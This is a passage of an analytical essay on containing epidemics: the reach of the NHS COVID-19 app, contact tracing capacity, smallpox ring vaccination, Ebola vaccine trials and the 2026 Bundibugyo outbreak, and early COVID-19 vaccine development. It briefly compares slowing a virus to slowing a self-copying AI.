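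An app can trace a contact only if both people use it. If users and non-users mix evenly, the share of contacts it covers is roughly the square of the share of people who use it, so coverage is 36% if 60% of people take part and 4% if 20% do. By December 2020, about 20% of the population of England and Wales had the app with tracing switched on. Only about half of the users who tested positive agreed to alert their contacts, which reduces coverage to about 2%.

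Even so, the app's estimated effect was large. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) used two methods to estimate how many cases the app averted between its launch and the end of December 2020. A model based on the number of alerts gave 284,000 (range 108,000 to 450,000). A comparison of neighboring areas with different levels of app use gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases from October to December, so by these estimates the app cut the total by 13% or 24%.

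Even 2% of contacts could matter because small reductions in spread compound. The virus goes through about 18 generations in three months. In an otherwise steady epidemic, lowering R by 2% in every generation leaves new infections 30% lower at the end and about 15% lower in total. The estimate of 13% is therefore possible, though it requires nearly everyone who got an alert to have stayed home in time. The estimate of 24% is harder to believe unless app users mostly met other app users.

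It may also reflect something else about those places. Kendall (2021), one of the co-authors, acknowledges in the post *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* that areas with more users had fewer cases but that it was hard to tell how much of this the app had caused. People who install a tracing app may be more careful in other ways. One piece of evidence points to the app itself. At the end of October its developers made it more sensitive, so that each case set off 2.9 times as many alerts, and its estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. This evidence comes from the comparison of areas, since the model uses alerts as an input and its estimate was bound to rise.

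Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that the app averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Several of them had proposed the app in 2020, so an outside evaluation would be welcome.

Apps can also find people whom an interview would miss, such as a stranger on a train. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (2021), Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues estimated that manual tracing could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts that Norway's app found. But automation sped up only the tracing step. No app could make Ana seek a test sooner or make Ben stay at home.

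### When cases outnumber tracers

Manual tracing can work very well on a small outbreak. By 5 March 2020 Singapore had found 117 cases, 92 of them infected locally. A large effort that included police investigators linked 75 of those 92 to a known patient or place. Ferretti and colleagues report that South Korea cut its daily cases from 909 on 29 February to 8 on 23 April. With a generation time of five days, a fall that steep implies an average R of about 0.65. Taiwan stopped local transmission after its first imported cases, and New Zealand went more than three months in mid-2020 without a known case of local spread.

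England reported an average of about 11,800 new cases a day in the week after 4 October 2020. Its tracing service had started with 25,000 tracers and had a budget of about £12 billion, but an official report in September had concluded that it had only "a marginal impact on transmission." Kendall and colleagues found that English and Welsh tracers reached fewer contacts per case whenever cases surged, while the contact-tracing app kept up.

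Contact tracing fails suddenly rather than gradually, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people have cut their contacts enough to hold R at 1.3, tracing every case would lower it to 0.9, and tracers can handle 1,000 cases a day. At 900 cases a day, they trace everyone and the outbreak shrinks. At 1,200, they trace five-sixths of cases, R is about 0.97, and the outbreak still shrinks. At 1,500, they trace two-thirds, R is 1.03, and the outbreak grows. The next generation brings more cases, so the tracers cover a smaller share of them, and R rises further toward 1.3.

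The tipping point in this example is about 1,330 cases a day. With the same virus and the same tracers, an outbreak dies out if it starts just below that number and grows out of control if it starts just above it. Scarabel and colleagues found the same behavior in their model. When tracing capacity is limited, a short interruption can let cases climb so high that restarting tracing no longer brings them under control.

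England's spreadsheet error produced a small version of this. When officials found the missing cases, they sent them to the tracers all at once, and newly reported cases jumped from an average of 4,853 a day in the week before the discovery to 21,140 on 4 October. Fetzer and Graeber found that tracing quality then fell in the areas where the most cases had gone missing.

### What distancing and borders did

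The countries that succeeded did much more than trace contacts. New Zealand closed its border to most travelers and ordered a national lockdown in March 2020. *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation* (Filonets, Solovchuk and colleagues, 2021) attributes Taiwan's success to masks as well as to tracing and isolation. A skeptic can reasonably say that tracing got credit for the effects of closed borders, which kept cases few enough to trace, and of distancing, which held R down.

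Comparisons across places cannot answer this very well. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population on reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, another systematic review, describes a study of 313 Chinese cities in which stricter tracing was correlated with fewer new cases on the same day, as well as one and two weeks later. Tracing cannot lower the case count on the day it happens, so at least some of that correlation must have another cause.

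Skeptics are probably right that contact tracing did less than its admirers claim. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, which simulated tracing on records of real encounters, found that tracing could control a returning outbreak only if masks and distancing had already lowered R, patients isolated quickly, and most people complied.

But tracing also reduced the amount of distancing needed. If R0 is 3 and there is no tracing, people have to give up two-thirds of their contacts to bring R down to 1. If tracing prevents 30% of the remaining transmission, they have to give up only 52%. Tracing alone would have left R at 2.1, but for a population that must keep up distancing for a year, keeping almost half of its contacts instead of a third is a considerable gain.

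In countries where contact tracing worked, it delayed the spread of the virus. It could not end any country's epidemic permanently, because the virus kept circulating elsewhere and travelers brought it back. The delay saved lives mainly because vaccines arrived at the end of 2020, and many people in those countries were vaccinated before they were first exposed. Slowing the spread of a self-copying AI would likewise be most valuable if defenders could use the time to produce a lasting remedy.

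## Smallpox: ring vaccination and eradication

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The variola virus, which causes it, circulated only among humans, and its severe form killed about 30% of patients. *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017) gives a figure of 10 to 15 million cases for 1967, when the disease was endemic in 33 countries. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

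Unlike the contact tracers of 2020, smallpox workers had a vaccine from the start. The English doctor Edward Jenner had described vaccination in 1798, and governments had since tried to end the disease by vaccinating as many people as they could. This worked in Europe and North America but not in the tropics. The final campaign became famous for ring vaccination, which extended contact tracing by vaccinating the contacts.

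### A vaccine shortage in eastern Nigeria

In 1965 William Foege, an American doctor, moved to Ogoja province in eastern Nigeria to work in community medicine for a church group. CDC later hired him as a smallpox consultant, he recalls in Global Health Chronicles' *Dr. William Foege* (2006). On 4 December 1966 a missionary asked him to look at possible cases in a remote area. According to Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles*, he and his team rode seven miles off-road on motorized bicycles and confirmed smallpox. They had little vaccine, and Foege then learned that no more was coming.

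Foege could not vaccinate everyone, so he asked missionaries and friends across the area to vaccinate only the close contacts of patients. He hoped this would at least weaken the outbreak, and it quickly ended. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) dates these events to early 1967 and lists them first among the observations that changed CDC's strategy.

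The idea predates Foege's outbreak. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace it to Leicester. Officials there relied on prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine from 1877, and added vaccination of contacts in the early 20th century. In 1946 C. W. Dixon faced an outbreak in Tripolitania, now part of Libya, with very little vaccine. He had his workers vaccinate everyone in a tent where they found a case, and move on to the surrounding tents only if they had vaccine left. Lane credits him with the term "ring vaccination".

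The global campaign plan that WHO's member states approved in 1966 also included vaccinating the contacts and neighbors of cases. But in West Africa, the campaign's organizers expected this to matter mainly at the end. *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, explains that mass vaccination was supposed to reduce cases first, and teams would then deal with the remaining outbreaks. Foege's experience suggested that teams didn't need to wait for cases to fall.

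### From West Africa to Somalia

CDC's teams in West Africa changed their strategy in the autumn of 1968. Smallpox cases there were low from September to January and high from February to June. Foege reasoned that if teams broke the few chains of transmission that survived the low season, far fewer cases would be left to start the next high season. Known cases rose at first, because people were now looking for them, and then fell fast. The region's last case was in Nigeria in May 1970 (Breman, 2021, *Smallpox Eradication*). This was much sooner than anyone had expected, according to *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998).

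Smallpox was harder to contain in India because teams usually heard of outbreaks too late. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), co-written by D. A. Henderson, who directed the global campaign, describes how clinics' reports of cases passed through a hierarchy of offices, where officials delayed them at each stop and sometimes altered them. India's health service therefore stopped waiting for reports. About 130,000 health workers periodically searched whole states, visiting every village and eventually every house within ten days. The first searches found dozens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India's last case came little more than 18 months after the first search.

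Breman counted more than 150,000 field workers searching for smallpox in India at one time, about one for every 4,000 people. Ring vaccination therefore saved a lot of vaccine but not much labor, and its scarcest resource was information about where the virus was.

The last natural case of severe smallpox was in Bangladesh in October 1975. The last natural case of either form was a milder one in the Somali port of Merca on 26 October 1977. After two more years of checks, an independent commission concluded in December 1979 that the disease was gone, and WHO's member states accepted its conclusion in May 1980.

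Laboratories still held samples of the virus, and in 1978 one of these caused an outbreak in Birmingham, England. *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021) reports that the number of laboratories holding the virus fell from 76 to 6 by May 1980, and that two hold it today.

### The procedure

By the 1970s, a team dealing with an outbreak worked in six steps.

1. *Search for cases.* Workers took a picture of a child with smallpox to markets and schools and asked who had seen anyone like that. Henderson found that children aged 8 to 12 knew almost everything that went on in their villages.
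2. *Confirm the diagnosis.* Severe chickenpox looked similar. Once outbreaks were few, laboratories tested samples from suspected cases.
3. *Isolate the patient.* At first, West African health services sent patients to smallpox hospitals, where care was so poor that families hid the sick. Teams later isolated patients at home. In the strictest version they supplied food and hired guards to watch the house day and night until the patient's scabs had fallen off.
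4. *List the contacts.* The team asked about everyone the patient had met since falling ill. It also sent word by telegram or telephone to the place where the patient had probably caught the disease and to any places the patient had visited since.
5. *Vaccinate outward.* Household members and other contacts came first, followed by their own contacts, which often meant the whole village. This second ring guarded against a failed vaccination or a missed contact in the first. Some teams used maps and censuses to check that they had vaccinated everyone within 5 kilometers, and they came back at night for people who had been at market or in distant fields.
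6. *Watch the contacts.* Someone checked them for fever and isolated them as soon as they fell ill.

A volunteer could learn in 15 minutes to vaccinate with a two-pronged needle, which used a quarter of the usual dose. Henderson says one person could easily vaccinate 500 people a day.

### Why the vaccine could catch up

*Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) puts the average time from infection to fever at 12.5 days. The rash followed about three days later. 2.7% of transmission happened before the fever, 21.1% between the fever and the rash, and 61.8% in the three days after the rash appeared. By then most patients were in bed, and they usually infected people who lived with them or nursed them.

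Smallpox had a generation time of about 16 days. With an R0 near 5, cases would double about once a week if nobody were immune. In West Africa, where many people were immune, a patient rarely infected three or more others.

Suppose Ana, who infected Ben in the COVID-19 example, has smallpox instead. A team finds her five days after her fever began and two days after her rash appeared. If she infected Ben when the rash appeared, two days ago, vaccination will probably protect him. If she infected him when her fever began, the vaccine will probably come too late to prevent the disease. But Ben is unlikely to infect many people for another ten days, so the team has time to watch him and vaccinate the people around him. With COVID-19, he would already be passing the virus on.

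Vaccination after infection could work because immunity from the vaccine developed faster than the disease. According to most accounts, people had to receive the vaccine within three or four days of infection, though the limit was seven days in one account from the early 20th century.

The evidence for this well-known window is limited. Nishiura and colleagues know of only one outbreak, in Leicester in 1903–04, with figures for both exposed people who stayed well after vaccination and those who fell ill. None of the 210 people vaccinated on the first day fell ill, compared with 0.6% of those vaccinated on the second day, 4.9% on the third, and 8.6% on the fourth or later. This is the pattern expected if early vaccination protects, but there was no similar group of unvaccinated people for comparison. An expert panel estimated that vaccination was 80–93% effective in the first three days and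 2–25% effective after that.

The searches were possible because villagers could recognize the rash without a doctor or a laboratory. Because no animal carried the virus, once every human chain of transmission in an area was broken, smallpox could return only from another area or from a laboratory.

### A simulated outbreak

Smallpox disappeared before researchers could measure what each part of the procedure contributed, so they have had to rely on models. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (Kretzschmar et al., 2004) simulated the release of the virus into a population with no immunity.

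Each patient in the model has about 2 close contacts a day, mostly at home, and about 15 casual ones. A close contact is five times as likely to catch the disease as a casual one. R0 is 5.23, made up of about 2.1 infections among close contacts and 3.1 among casual contacts.

In the main scenario, tracers reach close contacts one day after the patient's diagnosis and casual contacts after three days. They vaccinate 95% of the close contacts and 50% of the casual ones. The vaccine works perfectly within four days of infection and not at all later. Kretzschmar and colleagues ran each contained scenario 500 times:

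| R0 | Measures | R | Average number infected (range) | Average duration in days (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.23 | Isolation of patients only | 1.65 | Not contained | Not contained |
| 5.23 | Isolation and ring vaccination | 0.67 | 15 (1–123) | 82 (22–334) |
| 5.23 | The same, with monitoring of contacts | 0.53 | 6 (1–43) | 53 (20–288) |
| 10.46 | Isolation and ring vaccination, reaching 80% of casual contacts | 0.91 | 101 (2–663) | 229 (32 to over 900) |

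The numbers infected leave out people whom the vaccine protected in time.

Isolation reduces both kinds of transmission in the same proportion, so each case infects about 0.66 close contacts and 0.99 casual ones, giving an R of 1.65. Monitoring stops every contact the tracers find from infecting anyone. The tracers miss 5% of close contacts and 50% of casual ones, so R with monitoring is 0.53 (0.05 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.99). Without monitoring, R is 0.67, because some traced contacts get the vaccine too late and infect others.

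About 94% of the remaining transmission is among casual contacts, so containment depends on finding strangers as well as family. When R0 doubles, isolation alone leaves R at 3.3. Ring vaccination has to reach 80% of casual contacts to bring R to 0.91, and even then some outbreaks last more than two years. During such an outbreak, officials could easily conclude that a response was failing when it would eventually succeed.

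The model's results depend heavily on how quickly doctors recognize the disease. A late diagnosis gives the patient more time to infect people and uses up the four days after infection in which the vaccine works. Since casual contacts take three days to trace, the vaccine can protect only those infected on the day of diagnosis or the day before. If doctors diagnose patients one day later than in the main scenario, tracers have to reach a larger share of casual contacts. With a longer delay, ring vaccination without monitoring will probably fail. Monitoring makes the delay much less important, because a monitored contact cannot infect anyone, even if vaccinated too late.

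The first patient is especially easy to miss because nobody is expecting smallpox. If doctors don't diagnose that patient until the people he or she infected have become infectious, the modeled outbreak can range from 6 to 221 cases. Missed diagnoses were a real problem when travelers brought smallpox into Europe between 1950 and 1971. More than half of the resulting infections occurred in hospitals, where very sick patients lay undiagnosed and not fully isolated.

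Kretzschmar and colleagues assumed there would always be enough tracers. Using a model in which tracers were scarce, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2002 that mass vaccination would save more lives after a large attack. Lane objects that Kaplan's team also assumed that patients spread smallpox before they had symptoms and that tracers found only half of the contacts.

Porco, Holbrook and colleagues (2004), in *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, kept the limit on staff but made the disease more like historical smallpox. They started each outbreak with 10 cases in a town of 10,000 people. Ring vaccination usually succeeded if tracers could handle between one and five people a day for each initial case, but it sometimes failed if the virus spread very quickly. They assumed that tracers would find 95% of household contacts and 80% of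 work or social contacts. That is plausible for a frightening disease. In San Francisco's investigations of meningococcal disease in 2001–02, health workers reached all 62 household contacts and 32 of 38 others.

### Rings or mass vaccination

The editor Philip Sartwell, introducing an article by Henderson, wrote that vaccination around every local outbreak "gave the victory". Several cases seem to support him. Eastern Nigeria stopped transmission within five months of switching to ring vaccination, after vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people. Mali eradicated smallpox with 51% of its population vaccinated. In Sierra Leone, which had the highest reported smallpox rate in Africa, seven of 13 districts were free of the disease before mass vaccination was due to begin.

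High vaccination coverage did not always prevent outbreaks. After Foege and his colleagues vaccinated the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, an independent survey found that 88% of its people were effectively vaccinated. Soon afterward, the city had an outbreak of 33 cases.

Henderson disagreed with the popular account. He called a reliable, heat-stable vaccine "even more critical than surveillance-containment", and pointed out that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they could set up containment programs. In 1967 no more than 10% of the vaccine in use in the worst-affected countries met WHO's standards, but by 1973 all of it did. India and West Africa had recorded more vaccinations than they had people, yet smallpox continued, largely because so much of the vaccine was bad. Because the vaccine improved during the same years that teams turned to ring vaccination, it is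 hard to say how much each contributed.

Much of West Africa was also less vulnerable than the planners had assumed. *Western and Central Africa* reports that city dwellers were already moderately well vaccinated, and that 10 of the region's 21 countries had little or no smallpox by 1967. We can infer little from the 750,000 vaccinations in eastern Nigeria about how many of the other 11 million people were already immune.

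Even Abakaliki is weaker evidence against mass vaccination than it looks. Nishiura and colleagues cite an R0 estimate of 6.9 (range 4.5 to 10.1) from that outbreak. If 88% of people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, R is 6.9 × 0.12, or about 0.8. An outbreak should then die out by itself, though it may first infect several people, and more if those without immunity live close together. Mass vaccination probably kept the outbreak small, but health workers could not use it to find the remaining vulnerable people.

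The two methods reinforced each other. In Kretzschmar and colleagues' model, isolation alone fails, with an R of 1.65. If half the population were already immune and mixed evenly with the rest, R would be about 0.83, and isolation alone would succeed. That may be why Mali needed to vaccinate so few people. It also fits a judgment Lane cites, that rich countries would probably have eliminated smallpox by isolating patients promptly, even without a vaccine. That judgment, however, depends on something other than immunity keeping patients from infecting many people.

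The closest thing to an experiment comes from West Java, Indonesia. One district used ring vaccination alone, a second combined it with mass vaccination, and a third began with mass vaccination and switched to rings later. The results persuaded Indonesian officials that rings were better and helped WHO persuade India. But since all three districts eventually used rings, the comparison is mainly evidence that mass vaccination did not have to come first. Researchers later ran a controlled trial of ring vaccination against Ebola, but nobody ran one against smallpox. Nishiura and colleagues say that the effect of ring vaccination on smallpox usually cannot be separated from that of earlier vaccination.

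Mass vaccination and ring vaccination therefore probably both helped end smallpox. Immunity from mass vaccination made outbreaks smaller and slower, and in some countries that was enough to end the disease. But in India, decades of mass vaccination had not ended it, and ring vaccination with systematic searches did so in under two years. Fewer than 1% of Indian villages had smallpox at any one time, so teams could concentrate on those villages once they knew which ones they were.

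### A virus that did not adapt

The smallpox campaign is better evidence than SARS for the second step of the argument from epidemics, that people learn faster than pathogens change. WHO first asked countries to vaccinate 80% of their people, then 100%, and finally asked them to put most of their effort into finding outbreaks. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) quotes Foege's description of the campaign as "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth". Field workers came up with many of the campaign's best methods, including picture cards and rewards for reporting a case.

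The smallpox virus, variola, did not evolve to escape the vaccine. When vaccination failed in the 1960s, the vaccine was usually too weak, and better manufacturing solved the problem. Breman contrasts variola, a DNA virus, with the coronaviruses, which are RNA viruses and had already produced a more transmissible variant by the end of 2020.

Variola did change in other ways. Doctors first reported a much milder form in the late 19th century, and by the 1930s it was the only smallpox left in the United States. Mild cases can be harder to contain because patients who feel well enough to walk around can spread the disease widely, but isolation and vaccination ended this form too.

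Nearly 180 years, or about 4,000 generations of the virus, passed between Jenner's report and the last natural case. That overstates how long variola faced strong pressure without adapting, because for most of that time vaccination was patchy and the vaccine often poor. The intensive campaign lasted ten years, or a little over 200 generations. Variola would therefore probably have needed more than a decade to adapt under heavy pressure, while a well-run team could end an outbreak in weeks or months.

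The campaign could also spend years improving its methods because the facts they relied on stayed the same. In 1977, the rash still identified patients and the vaccine still worked. If a strain had begun to spread a week before the rash appeared, searchers would have found many patients too late to vaccinate the people those patients had infected within the four-day window.

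## Ebola: ring vaccination in a trial and in a conflict zone

Ebola has caused large epidemics even though it should, in principle, be easier to contain than smallpox. People catch it through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick with it or has died of it, so health workers can usually see whom to isolate. Estimates of its R0 range from 1 to 3. An epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that began in 2013 caused more than 28,000 reported cases, and an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo passed 12,000 in November 2026.

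Several related viruses cause Ebola, and a vaccine against one may not work against another. The Zaire virus caused the West African epidemic. Late in that epidemic, researchers tested ring vaccination in a randomized trial, which nobody had done for smallpox. Their vaccine, now sold as Ervebo, is a different live virus engineered to carry a surface protein of the Zaire virus.

### Rings assigned at random

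The trial began in Guinea in March 2015 under the name Ebola ça Suffit ("Ebola, that's enough"). Within a day or two of a laboratory confirming a case, a team visited the patient's community and asked permission to work there. A second team listed the patient's contacts, meaning people who had shared a home with the patient, exchanged visits, given unprotected care or prepared the body for burial. It then added the contacts' contacts, who were mostly neighbors. These people formed a ring, typically of about 80. Once the list was closed, the trial randomly assigned the whole ring to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later.

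*The ring vaccination trial* (2015), which sets out the design, explains why it was important to include contacts of contacts. Direct contacts might already be incubating the virus when the team arrived, too late for the vaccine to help, but their own contacts had probably not been exposed yet. About 95% of people who develop Ebola do so within 21 days of infection, so the 21-day wait was long enough to compare the immediate and delayed vaccination groups.

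The trial used delayed vaccination as a compromise. A placebo would have given a cleaner comparison, but the organizers considered it unacceptable to leave people at risk without a vaccine that might work. Fox Business' *Vaunted Ebola Vaccine Faces Questions* reports that American government doctors disagreed, because nobody yet knew whether the vaccine helped or harmed.

### The results and the dispute over them

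Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, counted only illnesses that began at least 10 days after a ring's assignment. People who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them. In those first 10 days, 20 eligible people fell ill in the immediate rings and 21 in the delayed rings, which suggests that the two groups had similar exposure. After that, the numbers diverged:

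| People compared | Cases in immediate rings | Cases in delayed rings | Estimated reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people against all eligible people | 0 of 2,108 | 16 of 3,075 | 100% (69% to 100%) |
| Vaccinated people against those who consented at the first visit | 0 of 2,108 | 10 of 1,429 | 100% (64% to 100%) |
| All eligible people, vaccinated or not | 7 of 3,212 | 16 of 3,075 | 65% (−47% to 91%) |
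| Everyone in the ring | 10 of 4,513 | 22 of 4,529 | 65% (−44% to 91%) |

Newspapers reported the 100% figure in the first row. People in a ring share an exposure, so the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of rings affected than on the number of people. The 16 cases in the delayed-vaccination group came from 7 of its 47 rings, while none of the 51 rings assigned to immediate vaccination had a case among vaccinated people. If the vaccine did nothing and 7 of the 98 rings were going to have such cases anyway, the chance that all 7 would be in the delayed group is about 0.5%.

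*Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), a National Academies committee report, gives a reason to doubt that the comparison behind that calculation was fair. The first row leaves out people in the immediate rings who did not get the vaccine, but keeps similar people in the delayed rings. If those who refused or were away had a higher risk of infection, the vaccine would look more effective than it was. The third row avoids this problem, but its interval includes zero. The committee thought the vaccine probably gave some protection, but said its true efficacy "could in reality be quite low or even zero".

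The 65% reduction in cases in the third row is consistent with an effective vaccine. Only 66% of eligible people in the immediate rings got the vaccine, so one that fully protected everyone who got it, and nobody else, would have cut cases by about 66%. The interval is wide because few rings had any cases.

The delayed rings also provide some evidence on whether people who consented were at lower risk. Of those who consented at the first visit, 0.7% later fell ill, compared with 0.4% of the other eligible people. This is the opposite of what the committee feared, though six of the ten cases among early consenters came from one ring. Another weakness of the comparison is that 67% of people in the immediate rings consented at the first visit, but only 46% in the delayed rings. The rates should have been about equal, because participants were supposed to learn their ring's assignment only after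 consenting. Some people may have known the assignment early, or the teams may have approached the two groups differently.

More randomized rings would have helped settle the matter. In July 2015 the trial's monitoring board stopped delaying vaccination, although the interim result had not met the statistical threshold set in advance. The board was reluctant to withhold a vaccine that seemed to work, and there were few new cases left to study. None of the 1,667 people vaccinated in later rings fell ill after the first 10 days, but by then the epidemic was fading. In earlier experiments, a single dose given at least a week before exposure had completely protected monkeys. On the combined evidence, the vaccine is very unlikely to be useless, but its true efficacy could be well below 100%.

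The trial provides less evidence about ring vaccination as a way to stop an outbreak. It compared immediate with delayed vaccination of rings, so it cannot show whether ring vaccination works better than mass vaccination. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues saw signs that vaccination also protected unvaccinated people nearby, since no cases appeared in the immediate rings more than 21 days after vaccination. But before then, 0.6% of unvaccinated eligible people in those rings had fallen ill, about the same as in the delayed rings.

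### The people a ring misses

Guinea had 476 Ebola cases during the trial, and the teams formed no ring around 281 of them (59%), mostly in the first weeks, while staff were still in training. They formed the other rings an average of 10 days after the patient's first symptoms. By the time these rings were assigned to immediate or delayed vaccination, 61% of the patients had died. In the immediate-vaccination rings, a third of the eligible people were not vaccinated, about two-thirds of them because they did not consent and most of the rest because they were away.

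A version of the SARS isolation formula shows how such gaps limit even an excellent vaccine. If a measure reaches a share *c* of transmission and prevents a fraction *e* of what it reaches, then

R = R0 × (1 − e × c).

If R0 is 2, the outbreak shrinks only if the product of *e* and *c* exceeds 0.5. A perfect measure that reaches 40% of transmission leaves R at 1.2, so the outbreak still grows, while a measure that reaches 80% of transmission and prevents 70% of what it reaches lowers R to 0.88. The virus's biology set the limit on reach for SARS, but for Ebola the limit comes mostly from whether people report illness, name their contacts and let teams in.

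### Four days or five months

How soon vaccination starts depends heavily on preparation. Uganda declared an outbreak of the Sudan virus on 30 January 2025, and IAVI (2025), the nonprofit that supplied an experimental vaccine, announced the first doses on 3 February. The vaccine was already in the country, and DevelopmentAid's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches in Uganda* reports that officials had chosen lead investigators and trained teams to run a trial during an outbreak. On the first day they defined three rings, one around a health worker who had died.

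Uganda had access to the same vaccine during its 2022 outbreak, which killed more than 70 people, but the outbreak ended before a trial could start, according to Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak*. Starting a trial in four days in 2025 was an improvement in organization, but it does not show that the vaccine worked, because the outbreak had only three confirmed cases when the trial began.

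Congo could also move quickly against the Zaire virus. *Ebola vaccination begins in DR Congos Kasai Province* (Anews, 2025) reports that health workers had begun ring vaccination by 14 September 2025, after an outbreak in Kasai Province. Their first 400 doses of Ervebo came from a stockpile in the capital, Kinshasa, and about 45,000 more had been approved from an international stockpile.

The 2026 outbreak was caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus, which had no licensed vaccine. Khaleej Times' *WHO says Ebola risk high regionally, low worldwide as deaths in Congo* (2026) dates the first suspected death to 20 April, although WHO thought the virus had been spreading for longer. A social media report drew attention to deaths on 5 May, and investigators collected samples a week later. Tests in Bunia had come back negative because they were for the Zaire virus, according to KBC's *DRC Ebola outbreak*.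 A laboratory in Kinshasa finally identified the cause. By 20 May there were 600 suspected cases.

Cases rose about tenfold over the next 14 weeks, reaching 5,794 by 26 August, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). They doubled roughly every month, though this compares suspected cases at the start with confirmed cases at the end.

WHO's advisers at first opposed using Ervebo outside carefully designed research. They recommended a randomized trial only in August, after animal studies suggested that the vaccine gave some protection against the Bundibugyo virus (Donmez 2026, *WHO experts recommend testing licensed Ebola vaccine against Bundibugyo virus in Congo*). The trial began on 23 October, more than five months after WHO had declared an international emergency. It added the first vaccine designed for the Bundibugyo virus on 30 November.

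This was a different virus from the one Ervebo targets, not one that had evolved to escape the vaccine, and nobody had a vaccine ready for it. Responders faced much the same problem as if the virus had evolved, because their usual test missed it and their stockpiled vaccine might not work.

### Rings in eastern Congo

An outbreak of the Zaire virus had struck the same part of eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020. Health workers had the Ervebo vaccine and used it early, but the outbreak still killed nearly 2,300 people, making it the second-deadliest Ebola outbreak on record at the time. That toll is hard to reconcile with a British university's claim, in its submission to REF, the national assessment of research, that quick deployment of the vaccine led to Congo's outbreaks in these years "being rapidly contained". The vaccine probably prevented many deaths, but armed conflict and distrust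 of the response kept teams from reaching many of the people who needed it.

The same obstacles returned in 2026. A ring starts with a known patient, so even with a good vaccine, responders can't form one around a patient who stays at home without their knowledge. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths were occurring outside treatment centers, according to a joint statement by the UN and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). By the time such a patient died, relatives might already be ill, and their contacts would need rings of their own. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reported that new cases were still appearing among people nobody had been monitoring.

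Some of this was beyond any health team's control. SABC News reported that two people died in a July attack on a treatment center. On 29 November a group attacked a clinic in the city of Beni shortly after staff from an Ebola treatment center had visited. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) describes that attack and the fighting that cut health teams off from some communities.

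WHO's representative in Congo, Dr. Ancia, warned in May that if the authorities used coercion, bodies would disappear and people with symptoms would avoid hospitals. West African families had likewise hidden smallpox patients to keep them out of hospitals. But clinics without basic supplies were spreading the virus, and late pay caused tension among health workers, so residents don't deserve most of the blame for the outbreak. In October, people were approaching the vaccine trial to ask to join, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*.

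Where teams could work, they often succeeded without a vaccine. The joint statement lists five early centers of the outbreak, including Mongbwalu and Butembo, where responders had stopped rapid transmission by November. The organizations were judging their own work, but Uganda's outbreak is further evidence. The Bundibugyo virus spread from Congo to Uganda, which ended its outbreak in July after 20 cases and two deaths. Uganda's task was easier because it knew which virus to look for and had far fewer cases to trace.

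Having an effective tool and being able to use it are therefore separate conditions. Responders in eastern Congo had a vaccine in 2018 but not enough access or trust, and the outbreak lasted into 2020. Uganda had no proven vaccine in 2026 but could find and isolate patients. In eastern Congo in 2026, responders lacked both a proven vaccine and reliable access, and more than 6,000 people died in about half a year. The second step of the argument from epidemics is that people learn and coordinate faster than pathogens change. Responders in Congo already knew how to stop Ebola, but coordination broke down, so the virus could keep spreading without changing.

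Even so, the response had an effect. WHO's count of confirmed cases in Congo rose from 5,794 on 26 August to 12,366 on 29 November, or about 480 a week, and the weekly figure in mid-November was still between 400 and 500. A steady number of new cases implies an R close to 1, unless many more were going uncounted in the conflict areas. At that level, a vaccine that prevented another 20% of transmission would make the outbreak shrink. A 50% effective vaccine would have to reach 40% of the remaining transmission to do that, including some among people not yet on any team's list.

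## COVID-19 vaccines: development, delivery and the virus's variants

Smallpox workers had a vaccine before their campaign began, and the Ebola trial in Guinea used one that had already protected monkeys. Nobody had a vaccine against COVID-19 when the virus began to spread. Companies and governments produced one in eleven months. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) note in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* that this typically takes a decade or more. By the time most of the world had a first dose, the virus had changed enough to infect many vaccinated people.

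### From genome to first dose

Scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design that used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that take up the vaccine make the virus's spike protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognize this protein, which the virus needs to enter cells.

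Moderna's vaccine then went through these stages before the United States authorized it:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making a first batch and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Small trials of safety, dose and immune response | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first efficacy result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
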